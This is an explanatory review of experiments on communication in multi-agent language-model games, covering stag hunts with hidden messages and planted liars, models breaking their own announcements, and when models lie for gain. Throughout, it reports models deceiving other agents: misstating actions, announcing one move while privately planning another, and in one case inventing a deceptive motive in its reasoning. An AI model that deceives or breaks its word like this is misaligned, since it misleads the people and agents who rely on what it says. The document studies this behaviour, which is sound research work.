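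Casey and colleagues also tried to make one open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest as the informed agent, with three copies of Gemma 4 31B as listeners. The unaltered model was deceptive in 86% of games. Shifting its internal activations towards honesty reduced this to zero at the strongest setting, and a form of honesty training reduced it to 6%. As the incentives would suggest, the model did worse for itself after these changes. It had a food room to itself in 80% of games before them, but in 27% with the strongest shift and 37% after training.

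Of the two honest versions, the model with shifted activations was more persuasive. No listener entered the death room when it gave the warnings, but at least one did in 22% of games with the trained model. Its warnings were longer, and 4% of listeners voiced doubt about them, compared with 37% for the trained model's one-line warnings. Casey and colleagues didn't vary length separately, so something else about the wording may have made the longer warnings more convincing.

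## Hidden messages and planted liars

One word from each agent was enough to bring Madmoun and Lahlou's groups to the efficient equilibrium. Every agent could see all four words, and none was programmed to lie. El Mir and colleagues changed each of these conditions but kept the payoffs of 10 for a successful stag hunt, 3 for hare and 0 for a failed stag hunt. Their main group had the same four models, Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, and two further groups included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

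Each condition had 20 trials of five rounds. Every model kept the same player number throughout a condition, and the temperature was 0, so many trials started from nearly identical prompts. These 20 trials therefore provide less evidence than 20 independent games would.

### Who sees which word

In the ring, each agent saw its two neighbours' words but not the word of the agent opposite. In the star, the hub agent saw every word, while the other three saw only the hub's. In one version, the prompt told agents which messages they could see. In the other, the program withheld the same words without telling the agents.

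| Words visible | Told: whole group hunts stag | Told: individual stag choices | Not told: whole group hunts stag | Not told: individual stag choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 24% | 80% | 88% |

Mixtral and DeepSeek caused most of the collapse in the ring. When told about the restriction, they hunted stag only 7% and 8% of the time, while Llama still did so 67% of the time and Qwen 59%. The hunt succeeds only if all four models choose stag, so these two brought the group's success rate close to zero.

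El Mir and colleagues conjecture that agents who know some messages are hidden wonder what the unseen players intend and so play safe, while agents who don't know take the messages they see at face value. The missing information alone can't explain the caution, because agents in the silent ring were missing the same messages and hunted stag every time.

### What else the prompts changed

Besides omitting the notice, the silent prompts replaced "4 players" with "a group of players". This change seems to have mattered even when all words were visible, as groups hunted stag together in 100% of rounds under the silent prompt, compared with 77% under the ordinary prompt. The agents could still infer the group size by counting the four words, so a small change in wording may account for the 23-percentage-point difference.

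Leaving out the number also changed what agents could believe about the game. An agent in the silent ring that saw words from two others could reasonably think it was in a group of three. It would then need to be only 55% sure of each, instead of 67%. An outer agent in the silent star might think it had just one partner, and would then need to be only 30% sure of it.

The prompts that disclosed the restriction also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" This comes close to instructing the model to do the reasoning that is supposed to explain the result. El Mir and colleagues' description implies that the question also appeared when all words were visible. If so, it can't have caused the collapse by itself, because those groups still succeeded 70% of the time. But it may have caused much of the collapse once there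 were unseen players to worry about.

Finally, the silent version removed unseen players' words and actions from the record of earlier rounds. El Mir and colleagues mention no such filter for the other version, so one agent's choice of hare there could deter every agent from hunting stag in the next round. The filter doesn't explain the result in the silent ring, because nobody there hunted hare and there were no such choices to remove.

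The safest comparisons are therefore within each version. Hiding words without notice did no harm in the ring and some in the star, while hiding them with notice did great harm in both. That fits the conjecture, but it doesn't show that models would treat unseen players as a risk without the extra question. An experiment could test this by adding the notice without the question and keeping the number of players in every prompt.

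*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of models could settle on a number, with no reward for any particular number. Groups of Qwen3-14B agents reached valid agreement 59.1% of the time when the prompt warned that saboteurs might be present, compared with 75.4% without the warning, although there were no saboteurs in either case. The prompt without the warning also assured agents that everyone was honest, so the gap could come from that reassurance as much as from suspicion.

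Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, found no comparable harm from partial visibility. Ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B played a stag hunt without messages. Each agent earned 20 for hunting stag if all ten did so, and 12 for hunting hare. The program varied how many of the others' past actions each agent could see, and told agents when they could observe only "some other agents". The groups reached the good equilibrium at essentially every level of visibility. So a model told that it sees only part of the group can still hunt stag, even when one defector would spoil the hunt. These agents were all the same model, though, and they were never asked whether cooperating was safe.

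### Almost common knowledge

Game theory gives a stronger reason to care about who has seen what. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The four words are common knowledge when they all appear on a list that everyone knows everyone can read, but not in the ring.

In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how much a small gap in common knowledge can matter. In his electronic mail game, retold here with the two hunters, there are deer on only some mornings, and only Artemis can tell. When she sees deer, her computer emails Calliope's, which automatically confirms receipt. Artemis's computer then confirms the confirmation, and the exchange continues until an email gets lost. Each email has a small probability *ε* of being lost.

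If Calliope hears nothing, she concludes that there are probably no deer, and hunts hare. If Artemis has seen deer but received no confirmation, either her email got lost (probability *ε*) or it arrived and the reply got lost (probability (1 − *ε*)*ε*). The first is slightly more likely, so the chance that Calliope has heard about the deer is (1 − *ε*)/(2 − *ε*), just under one half. If the belief threshold is at least one half, Artemis hunts hare.

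Next, suppose Calliope has received one email and replied, but heard nothing more. By the same calculation, her reply probably got lost, which would leave Artemis in the position just described, hunting hare. So Calliope hunts hare too. The argument repeats after any number of emails, so both hunters hunt hare even after a hundred confirmations, when both know that there are deer.

The argument holds with Aumann's threshold of 7/8 but can fail with a lower one. In a two-player game with payoffs of 10, 3 and 0, the threshold is 0.3, so a nearly even chance that Calliope received the first email is enough for Artemis to hunt stag. Theorists have a weaker condition for such cases, called common *p*-belief, which replaces certainty at every step with a probability of at least *p*.

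*Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) extends Rubinstein's reasoning to networks. In its model, agents pass on private evidence about whether conditions are good enough for a risky action to succeed. Even in good conditions, the action succeeds only if all of an agent's neighbours take it too. On an infinite line, if the threshold is high enough, agents take only the safe action in equilibrium, however far the evidence travels. On a two-dimensional grid, they can coordinate on the risky action if the evidence travels far enough. This is because neighbours on a grid differ by many pieces of evidence, whose average is predictable, whereas those on a line always differ by one piece, which neither can predict for the other.

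Neither theory predicts the collapse that El Mir and colleagues saw. Their agents all had the same payoffs in their prompts and weren't missing any fact like the presence of deer. Everyone hunting stag was still an equilibrium in the ring. An agent that was 90% sure of each neighbour needed only 37% confidence in the agent opposite to reach the required combined probability of 0.3 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.37). In the star, an outer agent that was 90% sure of the hub needed about 58% confidence in each of the two agents it couldn't see. If agents fell below these levels, ordinary doubt about unseen partners would be enough to explain it, without any chain of reasoning about what others know.

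### An agent that always says "stag"

In their second test, El Mir and colleagues replaced one agent with a program that always announced "stag" and always hunted hare. They call this agent Byzantine, a computer science term for a participant that may behave arbitrarily or maliciously. (Models also break their announcements without being told to.) One liar makes group success impossible, so the success rate would be 0% whatever the other agents did. The useful evidence is how often the honest agents kept hunting stag.

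| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Honest agents' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% | 8.0 |
| One liar | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% | 1.5 |
| Two liars | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% | 1.7 |
| One liar, hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% | 2.4 |

Nearly all agents trusted the messages in round 1, but more than half hunted hare in round 2. A second liar made them more cautious, even though one is enough to make every stag hunt fail.

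A liar in the star had a less clear effect. Honest agents hunted stag 13% of the time when the hub lied and 28% when an outer agent lied, compared with 24% in the star with notice and no liar. Only a lying hub did visible extra harm, although El Mir and colleagues conclude that restricted visibility and lying make each other worse.

With the liar that hunted hare half the time, the group could succeed in up to half of the rounds. If all three honest agents had kept hunting stag, each would have averaged 5 points a round, more than the certain 3 from hare. But groups succeeded in only 12% of rounds. For stag to be the better choice, an honest agent needed at least a 60% chance that both other honest agents would hunt it too, or about 77% for each. By round 2, only 62% of honest agents hunted stag, so hare had become the better choice for each agent, though not for the group.

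This liar averaged 2.64 points a round, against 2.37 for the honest agents. El Mir and colleagues describe the difference as a premium for deception, but it is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The liar would have earned more, 3 points a round, by always hunting hare. Lying can't raise a hare hunter's payoff in this game, so the planted agent's lies can hurt the other agents but can't benefit the liar.

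### Which models give up

El Mir and colleagues sorted the models by how they responded to the liar that always hunted hare. They called a model defection-prone if, in more than half of its trials, it hunted hare in every round after the first betrayal. They called the others cooperation-persistent. The defection-prone models earned 2.42 points a round, while the cooperation-persistent models earned 0.45.

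With a liar present, an honest agent earns 3 points when it hunts hare and nothing when it hunts stag, so we can infer from these payoffs how often the agents chose each. An agent that hunts stag once and then hare four times averages 2.4, almost exactly what the defection-prone models got. The persistent models must have hunted stag about 85% of the time.

Trying again is not always a mistake, since an honest agent doesn't know that its partner is a fixed program. Suppose an agent with four rounds left tries stag once more. If the group recovers and stays on stag, the agent earns 40 points. If the attempt fails and the agent switches to hare, it earns 9, compared with 12 from hunting hare throughout. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if the chance of recovery is at least about 10%. By the last round, the chance must be at least 30%, but Qwen sometimes hunted stag even then, after four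 failures in a row. In one trial, it reasoned that the repeated friendly words might be a sign of growing trust.

The next table gives the number of trials in which each model switched permanently to hare, out of those in which it was honest.

| Model | Main group | Second group | Third group | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 13/13 | 15/15 | 17/17 | 11/11 | 17/17 |
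| DeepSeek | 19/19 | – | 15/15 | 14/14 | 15/17 |
| Qwen | 2/15 | 7/15 | 2/14 | 0/14 | 0/18 |
| Llama | 3/13 | – | – | 0/14 | 1/18 |
| GPT-4o | – | 13/13 | 14/14 | 5/11 | 5/16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 17/17 | – | – | 8/14 |

Mixtral and DeepSeek nearly always gave up, and Llama rarely did. The labels for the other models are less certain. GPT-4o was defection-prone in both groups of four but persistent in the larger groups. Claude gave up in every trial in one setting and in only 57% in another. Qwen was persistent throughout, but giving up in one more trial in the second group would have made it defection-prone there.

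These changes may not be due to group size, because El Mir and colleagues enlarged the group by adding different models. GPT-4o had one persistent partner, Qwen, in the groups of four, and two, Qwen and Llama, in the larger groups. The count for GPT-4o also includes trials in which it hunted hare from round 1, before anyone had betrayed it. It did this in 8 of its 13 trials in the second group and 4 of 14 in the third.

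The types also depend on the prompt. When agents in the ring knew about the restriction, the same two models were again cautious and the same two persistent, but these types disappeared when the program hid the words without telling the agents. El Mir and colleagues suggest that persistence could be an unwanted side effect of training models to be cooperative, though they can't separate the effect of training from the effects of size or other differences between model families.

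### When one defector isn't fatal

Much of the damage in these experiments comes from the unanimity rule. If three stag hunters out of four were enough, and the payoff for hunting hare were still 3, a stag hunter would need at least two of the other three to join in. The table shows how sure an agent would have to be that each of the others will hunt stag, if they choose independently.

| Stag hunters needed | No known liar | One known liar |
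|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.67 | Success impossible |
| 3 of 4 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Under the second rule, one liar would probably not have started a collapse. About 98% of honest agents hunted stag in round 1, so all three would have done so in roughly 94% of trials and earned 10 points each. The liar would have earned 3 points, 7 fewer than if it had kept its word.

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, in which seven models played stag hunts that needed only some of the group to succeed. In groups of five where three stag hunters were enough, the hunt succeeded in 97% of rounds with one corrupted agent and 12% with four. A program corrupted an agent by reversing its choice, showing the reversed choice to later agents and counting it as the real one. The reversals themselves therefore explain most of the fall. If all five agents choose stag and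 the program reverses four of them, only one stag hunter is left. Judged by the agents' original choices, success would have fallen only from 97% to 78%. The experiment shows that groups can tolerate a defector when the hunt doesn't need every member, but it doesn't test how they respond to lies, because the choice the others saw was always the one that counted.

Deceptive agents can prevent agreement even when the rules don't require their cooperation. In Berdoz and colleagues' agreement task, only the honest agents had to settle on the same number, and a two-thirds vote ended the game. Eight honest agents could therefore have succeeded despite one saboteur, but agreement collapsed, mostly because groups ran out of time. The honest agents' instructions may have contributed, because one line required all agents to propose the same number to win, while another required this only of the honest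 ones.

A group also cannot absorb a defection if it has no margin left. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six agents who could not exchange messages had to contribute 120 units to a pool over ten rounds or risk losing their savings. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents never missed the target, and each agent almost always contributed exactly a sixth. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 absorbed the same shortfall because they contributed more than their share, though in Grok's case this wasted much of what the agents had. Likewise, under a three-of-four rule, three honest agents have no margin left once the fourth has defected.

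It also matters whether the defector shares in the group's success. A defector in the tolerant stag hunt doesn't, because a hare hunter gets 3 whether or not the others catch the stag. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, studied a game in which the defector does share. Four copies of Gemma 3 12B could harvest a common resource or do the unpaid cleaning that kept it going. When one agent was instructed to deceive and the other three to be benevolent, the deceiver earned 3.76 a round without messages, compared with 2.14 for each of the others. With messages, the deceiver earned 7.13 and the others earned 1.38 each. Messages slightly raised the group's total, but the deceiver's earnings rose by more than the total did.

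### Removing the liar

Under a unanimity rule, identifying the liar and ignoring its words doesn't help the honest agents, because its action still counts. They need a way to hunt without it. According to *Efficient coordination in weakest link games*, groups of people who could choose their neighbours reached full efficiency, with welfare about 50% higher than in groups that couldn't. Members excluded those who made little effort, and the excluded then raised their effort.

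There is little comparable evidence for language models. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) let eight agents drop or add partners in a public goods game, but it had no condition with fixed partners, so the effect of exclusion is unknown. Knowing a partner's record may not be enough to sustain cooperation. In *CoopEval* (2026), reputation worked much less well than repeated play, and models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

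No experiment appears to have let language models exclude an agent that announces "stag" but hunts hare. If the three honest agents in El Mir and colleagues' game could continue without the liar, each would need to be 55% sure that each of the other two would hunt stag. Qwen and Llama would probably be ready to hunt stag at once. Mixtral is harder to predict, because it never returned to stag after a betrayal, and we don't know whether removing the liar would change that.

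## Agents that break their own announcements

The liars in El Mir and colleagues' experiment were programs with fixed instructions. Language models also break announcements without being told to, as GPT-5.2 and Llama agents did early in the weakest-link game. A broken announcement isn't necessarily deceptive. Artemis may say "stag", hear Calliope say "hare", and sensibly hunt hare. She deceives Calliope only if she says "stag" while planning to hunt hare. An experiment that only compares announcements with actions counts both cases as lies.

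People keep some promises that they would gain by breaking. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied a game in which one person decides whether to enter a partnership and the other then decides whether to roll a die. Rolling gives the first person $12 with probability 5/6 and otherwise nothing. A selfish partner wouldn't roll, and could blame the first person's bad result on luck. Promises still made partners more likely to roll. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to guilt aversion, arguing that people dislike letting others down and that a promise raises what they think the other person expects. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, found that changes in expectations couldn't account for the effect, which suggests that people also value keeping their word for its own sake.

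Neither motive is always strong enough to make people keep their word. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, most senders who announced cooperation then defected. Both motives also concern promises that people chose to make, which matters for the largest experiment on models.

### Announcements the models didn't make

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a one-shot companion to *When Agents Lie*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six games with groups of three to five. A prompt gave the rules, told the model to maximise its payout, and stated what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced. The model then chose its action. The model hadn't written its own announcement, and there were no other agents to mislead.

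The models' actions differed from the assigned announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues sorted the deviations into four classes, assuming that everyone else would do as announced. The last column shows how often the models made each kind of deviation when they could.

| Class | Agent's own payoff | Group's welfare | Rate when possible |
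|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Doesn't fall | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't rise | Rises | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise | 19.3% |

Many of the win-win deviations would bother nobody. Suppose an agent in the weakest-link game announces an effort of 5, but the lowest effort the others announce is 2. Keeping its word would earn it 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4. Lowering its effort to 2 would earn it 2 and leave the group's lowest effort unchanged.

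The overall deviation rate of 56.6% is below the 66.7% average expected from a player that ignored its own announcement. The program paired every announcement the model could have made with every relevant set of announcements by the others, so such a player would deviate half the time in the three games with two actions and five times out of six in the three games with six actions. GPT-5-mini deviated exactly 66.7% of the time at every group size. Only Gemini 3 Flash deviated more often, so most of the models gave their assigned announcements some weight.

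Ignoring the announcement was also the best way to pursue the goal in the prompt. In a one-shot game, an agent's best action depends on what the others will do, so its own earlier words matter only if they change what the others do. Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned commitments would probably break their own too. But a model may treat its own sentence differently from one that a program attributed to it, as people might.

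### When keeping the announcement was the best reply

Coordination depends most on whether agents keep an announcement that is already their best reply, as every agent's is at an equilibrium. Shi and colleagues don't report how often agents do this, but we can calculate it for some games from their breakdown by class.

In the weakest-link game, six of the nine models deviated from their announcements only when doing so raised their own payoff. A model can't raise its payoff by deviating from an equilibrium, so these six never broke announcements that formed one. Three of them, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, also deviated whenever the announced effort wasn't their best reply. The other three models, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B, sometimes deviated without raising their payoff, and some of these deviations may have been at equilibria.

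The result was similar in the public goods game, where contributing nothing is always best for the individual. None of the nine models contributed after announcing that it would contribute nothing.

The diner's dilemma is an exception. Diners split the bill equally, and each orders either an expensive dish, which costs 8 and is worth 10 to the person eating it, or a cheap one, which costs 2 and is worth 5. In a group of five, switching to the expensive dish gains a diner 5 in enjoyment and adds 6/5 = 1.2 to their share of the bill. This leaves them 3.8 better off whatever the others order, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to order the expensive dish. Yet Llama 3.3 70B ordered the cheap dish every time its assigned announcement was the expensive one, even when everyone else had announced the expensive dish too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the three GPT-5 models never did this.

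Claude's behavior in the El Farol bar game was a stranger exception. In this game, each visitor gets 10 if fewer than half the group go and −5 otherwise, and anyone who stays home gets 0. In groups of three and four, Claude did the opposite of its assigned announcement in every scenario. This raised its payoff half the time and lowered it the other half, so the incentives don't explain it.

These results are each model's most common answer in five attempts, so a model may have deviated in some of the individual attempts.

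### What the models wrote about it

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 individual deviations. They conclude that most promise-breaking happens without the model showing any awareness of it. Their counts give a more mixed picture:

| Reasoning | Share of deviations |
|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the announcement | 50% |
| Mentions it, but not the change | 4% |
| Acknowledges the change in neutral language | 30% |
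| Uses words such as "betray", or reasons strategically about it | 16% |

Models acknowledged the change in 46% of cases, and only four of the nine failed to acknowledge it in most of their cases. GPT-5-mini didn't mention the announcement in 83% of its deviations, while Qwen3-235B left it out in only 19%. The prompt asked for "brief reasoning", and some companies filter the reasoning they release, so not mentioning the announcement is weak evidence that a model overlooked it.

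An agent's explicit reasoning can also mislead. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it had announced a catch of 0 fish "to encourage others to catch more". The program had chosen that announcement, so Claude seems to have invented a deceptive motive for something it hadn't done. In another example, Qwen3-30B concluded that it should keep its announcement of 0, but the experiment recorded its choice as 5, so at least one recorded deviation may have been a slip rather than a decision.

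### Announcements the models wrote themselves

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had agents write a private plan before each announcement, which makes it possible to tell a lie from a change of mind. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model. The figures in brackets show the share of those breaks in which the announcement contradicted the private plan.

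| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Shared lake | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |

In the shared lake game, each agent catches up to 5 fish, but everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 15. In the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1, but all five get −5 if nobody volunteers.

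No model was consistently honest or dishonest across the games. Claude broke none of its announcements in the weakest-link game but 62% in the volunteer's dilemma. Llama was the most reliable model in the lake game and the least reliable in the bar game.

Where agents broke their announcements most often, they had nearly always planned to. This is the best evidence of deception in these experiments, because the agent had written down one action and then announced another. But the prompt asked about actions and announcements separately, which may have encouraged this. The agent also saw its plan again just before choosing, which may have made it more likely to follow the plan. And the written plan may not have produced the action.

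GPT-5.2's broken announcements in the volunteer's dilemma look more like changes of mind, since only 4% contradicted its plan. An agent that honestly intends to volunteer has a good reason to back out once someone else has offered.

The same reasoning can lower everyone's payoff. Claude agents and Llama agents both averaged exactly −5 in the first round of this game, which is possible only if nobody volunteered in any of the 20 games with either model. Since 60% of the Claude agents and 98% of the Llama agents broke their announcements in that round, those agents must have announced that they would volunteer. A lone offer to volunteer is self-committing, because if the others believe it and hold back, the speaker does best by volunteering. When several agents make the offer, each can leave the volunteering to someone else.

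Llama agents had a similar problem at the bar. They almost always announced they would go and then stayed home. Their payoffs imply that they went only once in 1,000 decisions. Each may have expected a crowd because the others had said they would go. Two agents could have gone each time and earned 10 apiece.

### Becoming honest without cooperating

Rates of broken announcements also changed over the ten rounds. In the diner's dilemma, Claude's rate fell from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second and then stayed between 12% and 28%. GPT-5.2's rate in the same game never fell below 90%. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 97% to 5% and Claude's from 100% to 8%. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to about a third.

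Payoffs show whether agents became honest by changing their actions or their words. In the diner's dilemma, Claude agents stopped announcing the cheap dish, but their average payoff stayed at about 2.00, which is what everyone gets when all five order the expensive one.

In the public goods game, each agent has 5 tokens, and the group shares 1.5 times whatever its members contribute. The average payoff is therefore 5 plus half the average contribution. GPT-5.2's agents became honest about how little they would contribute, and their average payoff of 5.03 in the last round implies that they contributed almost nothing. Only Claude's agents became more cooperative as well as more honest. Their average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so their average contribution rose from nothing to about 2.1 tokens.

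### Announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one

Llama and GPT-5.2 agents broke almost the same share of announcements in the diner's dilemma, but GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.00 a round while Llama agents earned 2.99, close to the 3.00 each diner gets when everyone orders the cheap dish. Llama agents were therefore announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, as the older Llama model did in the one-shot experiment.

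It is hard to call this lying for gain, because a Llama agent would have earned 3.8 more by doing what it announced. The false announcement also couldn't have helped it by changing what the others ordered, at least within a single round, because a selfish diner does best by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others order.

When these agents announced "expensive", they ordered "cheap" 98% of the time, so a listener who noticed the pattern could have predicted the order almost perfectly. But the agents gave each other an average trust rating of only 1.07 out of 5, where 1 means that the other agent will definitely defect or lie. They apparently gave more weight to the false announcements than to the cooperation that followed.

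### When different models eat together

The Llama agents' habit lowered payoffs once they played with other models. The table shows average payoffs in the diner's dilemma when one agent ran on a different model from the other four.

| Different agent | Other four agents | Its payoff: announcing first / last | Payoff of the four: when it announced first / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 / 0.23 | 2.37 / 2.68 |
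| Llama | Claude | 0.02 / −0.10 | 2.62 / 2.67 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15 / 6.31 | 2.60 / 1.82 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 / 5.54 | 1.95 / 1.98 |

Groups that mixed only Claude and GPT-5.2 earned about 2.00 each, because everyone ordered the expensive dish.

Shi and colleagues argue that Llama loses to GPT-5.2 and Claude because it treats the other models' announcements as commitments and adjusts to them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk.

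Shi and colleagues' other results don't support this account well. When all five agents ran on Llama, everyone announced the expensive dish and nearly everyone ordered the cheap one, so they weren't following each other's announcements. When one Llama agent announced first in a group with four Claude agents, Llama's orders matched Claude's announcements 55% of the time, while Claude's orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. Llama still lost more in this group than it did among GPT-5.2 agents.

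A simpler explanation is that Llama often orders the cheap dish, which gives it a lower payoff than partners who order the expensive one. The payoffs imply that a lone Llama agent announcing first ordered the cheap dish about 31% of the time among GPT-5.2 agents and 52% among Claude agents. Among copies of itself, Llama ordered it nearly 100% of the time, so it did respond to its partners. But it may have responded as much to their earlier orders as to their announcements.

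In an unexplained reversal, two Llama agents grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.85 more than the others. The labels for some groups of this kind may be mixed up. In the bar game, for example, when one GPT-5.2 agent announced first among four Llama agents, GPT-5.2 broke 44% of its announcements and Llama broke 98%. With two GPT-5.2 agents and three Llama agents, the reported rates were nearly swapped, at 93% for GPT-5.2 and 43% for Llama.

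Payoff gaps depended heavily on the game. They were small in the weakest-link game and never exceeded about 0.6 in the volunteer's dilemma. Shi and colleagues also describe the gaps in the bar game as small, but their full results show a gap of 8.51 between one Claude agent and four Llama agents. The Claude agent went to the bar while the Llama agents stayed at home. The Llama agents also stayed at home when they played among themselves, and they earned almost nothing in both cases. The Claude agent therefore didn't exploit them as an agent does in the diner's dilemma by ordering the expensive dish, which everyone else helps pay for.

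### Do models lie more when it pays?

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, directly varied the incentive to lie. They tested 18 models, most of them now old, in one-shot games with two actions. The model chose an action in secret, then wrote a free-text message to the other player, who moved last. The prompt told the model to earn as many points as possible but did not suggest lying.

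The main game was matching pennies, in which the model won 20 points if the two actions matched and the other player won 20 if they didn't. A model that had chosen A could gain by claiming to have chosen B, if the other player believed it. Taylor and Bergen compared this game with several alternatives, running each version 144 times per model.

| Comparison with matching pennies | Models that misstated their action significantly less often |
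|---|---|
| Every payoff is zero | 11 of 18 |
| The other player has already chosen | 11 of 18 |
| The prompt adds that lying is morally wrong | 8 of 18 |
| Stag hunt | 4 of 18 |

Changing the order of moves gives the most informative comparison because it changes the message's usefulness but not the payoffs. Most models misstated their action less often when the message came too late to influence the other player. Models that did better on two separate reasoning tests also tended to respond more to differences in a message's usefulness, although not every correlation was significant. In matching pennies, the reasoning versions of two models misstated their actions much more often than the ordinary versions. Other aspects of training may explain these gaps, so they don't show that reasoning itself causes deception.

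Even the most deceptive models misstated their action only about half the time in matching pennies. Lying exactly half the time makes messages useless to the listener, as in a babbling equilibrium. A model that always lied would be predictable, because the other player could assume the opposite of what it said.

The stag hunt results fit the incentives less well. Across all the models, 244 messages announced stag after the model had chosen hare, while only 66 announced hare after it had chosen stag. In the version that Taylor and Bergen illustrate, hare paid 10 whatever the other player did, so a model that had chosen hare had nothing to gain by saying "stag". The models also chose before they spoke. In Charness's experiment, most of the hare hunters who played in that order falsely announced stag. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves by proposing the better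 outcome while choosing the safe action. The models may also have written what sounded cooperative without considering whether it was true.

Incentives therefore partly explain when models lie. Most of the models in this experiment lied more when a lie could change the outcome, and most models in the one-shot weakest-link game always kept an announcement when it was already their best reply. But Llama broke its word in the diner's dilemma even though this lowered its own payoff, and some models falsely said "stag" when they gained nothing by it. A listener therefore can't judge how far to trust a particular model from the payoff table alone.

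To judge whether talk can sustain an efficient equilibrium, we want to know how often agents keep their word after everyone has announced the efficient action. Clark and colleagues measured this for pairs of people, who nearly always kept their word in one stag hunt but usually didn't in the other. The experiments in which models write their own announcements provide a comparable figure only for Claude Opus 4.6 in the weakest-link game, where it always kept its word.

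## Talk between the rounds of a repeated game

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Susan's promise of high effort is worthless because she will slack whatever Roberto believes. If they will work together again, she can promise to work hard for as long as he does. Talk can then matter because repetition adds equilibria that both players prefer to mutual slacking.

### How repetition changes a dilemma

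In the prisoner's dilemma that Tirapongprasert and colleagues gave to language models, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Under conditional cooperation, both players cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. The discount factor δ is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the current one. It can represent patience or the chance of another round.

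Cooperating in every round is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The prompts gave a 70% chance of another round (δ = 0.7). Against a conditional cooperator, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 7.33, so conditional cooperation is an equilibrium. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by cooperating with a partner who always defects. The table gives the total payoff to the player choosing the row.

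| | Partner cooperates conditionally | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate conditionally** | 10 | 2.33 |
| **Always defect** | 7.33 | 3.33 |

These are the payoffs of a stag hunt. Conditional cooperation gains 2.67 if the partner does the same and loses 1 if not, so it pays off on average only if a player believes the partner will cooperate conditionally with a probability above 1/(1 + 2.67), or about 0.27. This threshold rises to 0.5 when δ is 0.6, and to 1 when δ is 0.5. The repeated game also has equilibria that favour one player, so not all of its equilibria are Pareto-ranked, but these two are.

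"I'll cooperate as long as you do" is therefore self-committing but not self-signalling, because a player who plans to defect forever gets 7.33 if the partner believes the message and 3.33 if the partner doesn't. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, note that no agreement between colluding firms can be self-signalling.

The argument also depends on the players not knowing which round will be the last. If both know that it is round ten, they will defect in that round whatever happened before. Nothing they do in round nine can affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and so on back to the first round.

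### Repairing trust after an accident

Conditional cooperation is fragile when players make mistakes. Tirapongprasert and colleagues reversed each action with 10% probability, so in any round there was a 19% chance that at least one of two cooperators would appear to defect. With δ = 0.7, the accidents alone would lower two cooperators' expected total only from 10 to about 9.6. If neither ever forgave a defection, it would fall to about 8.0. But a player who forgives everything gives the partner an incentive to defect and call it an accident.

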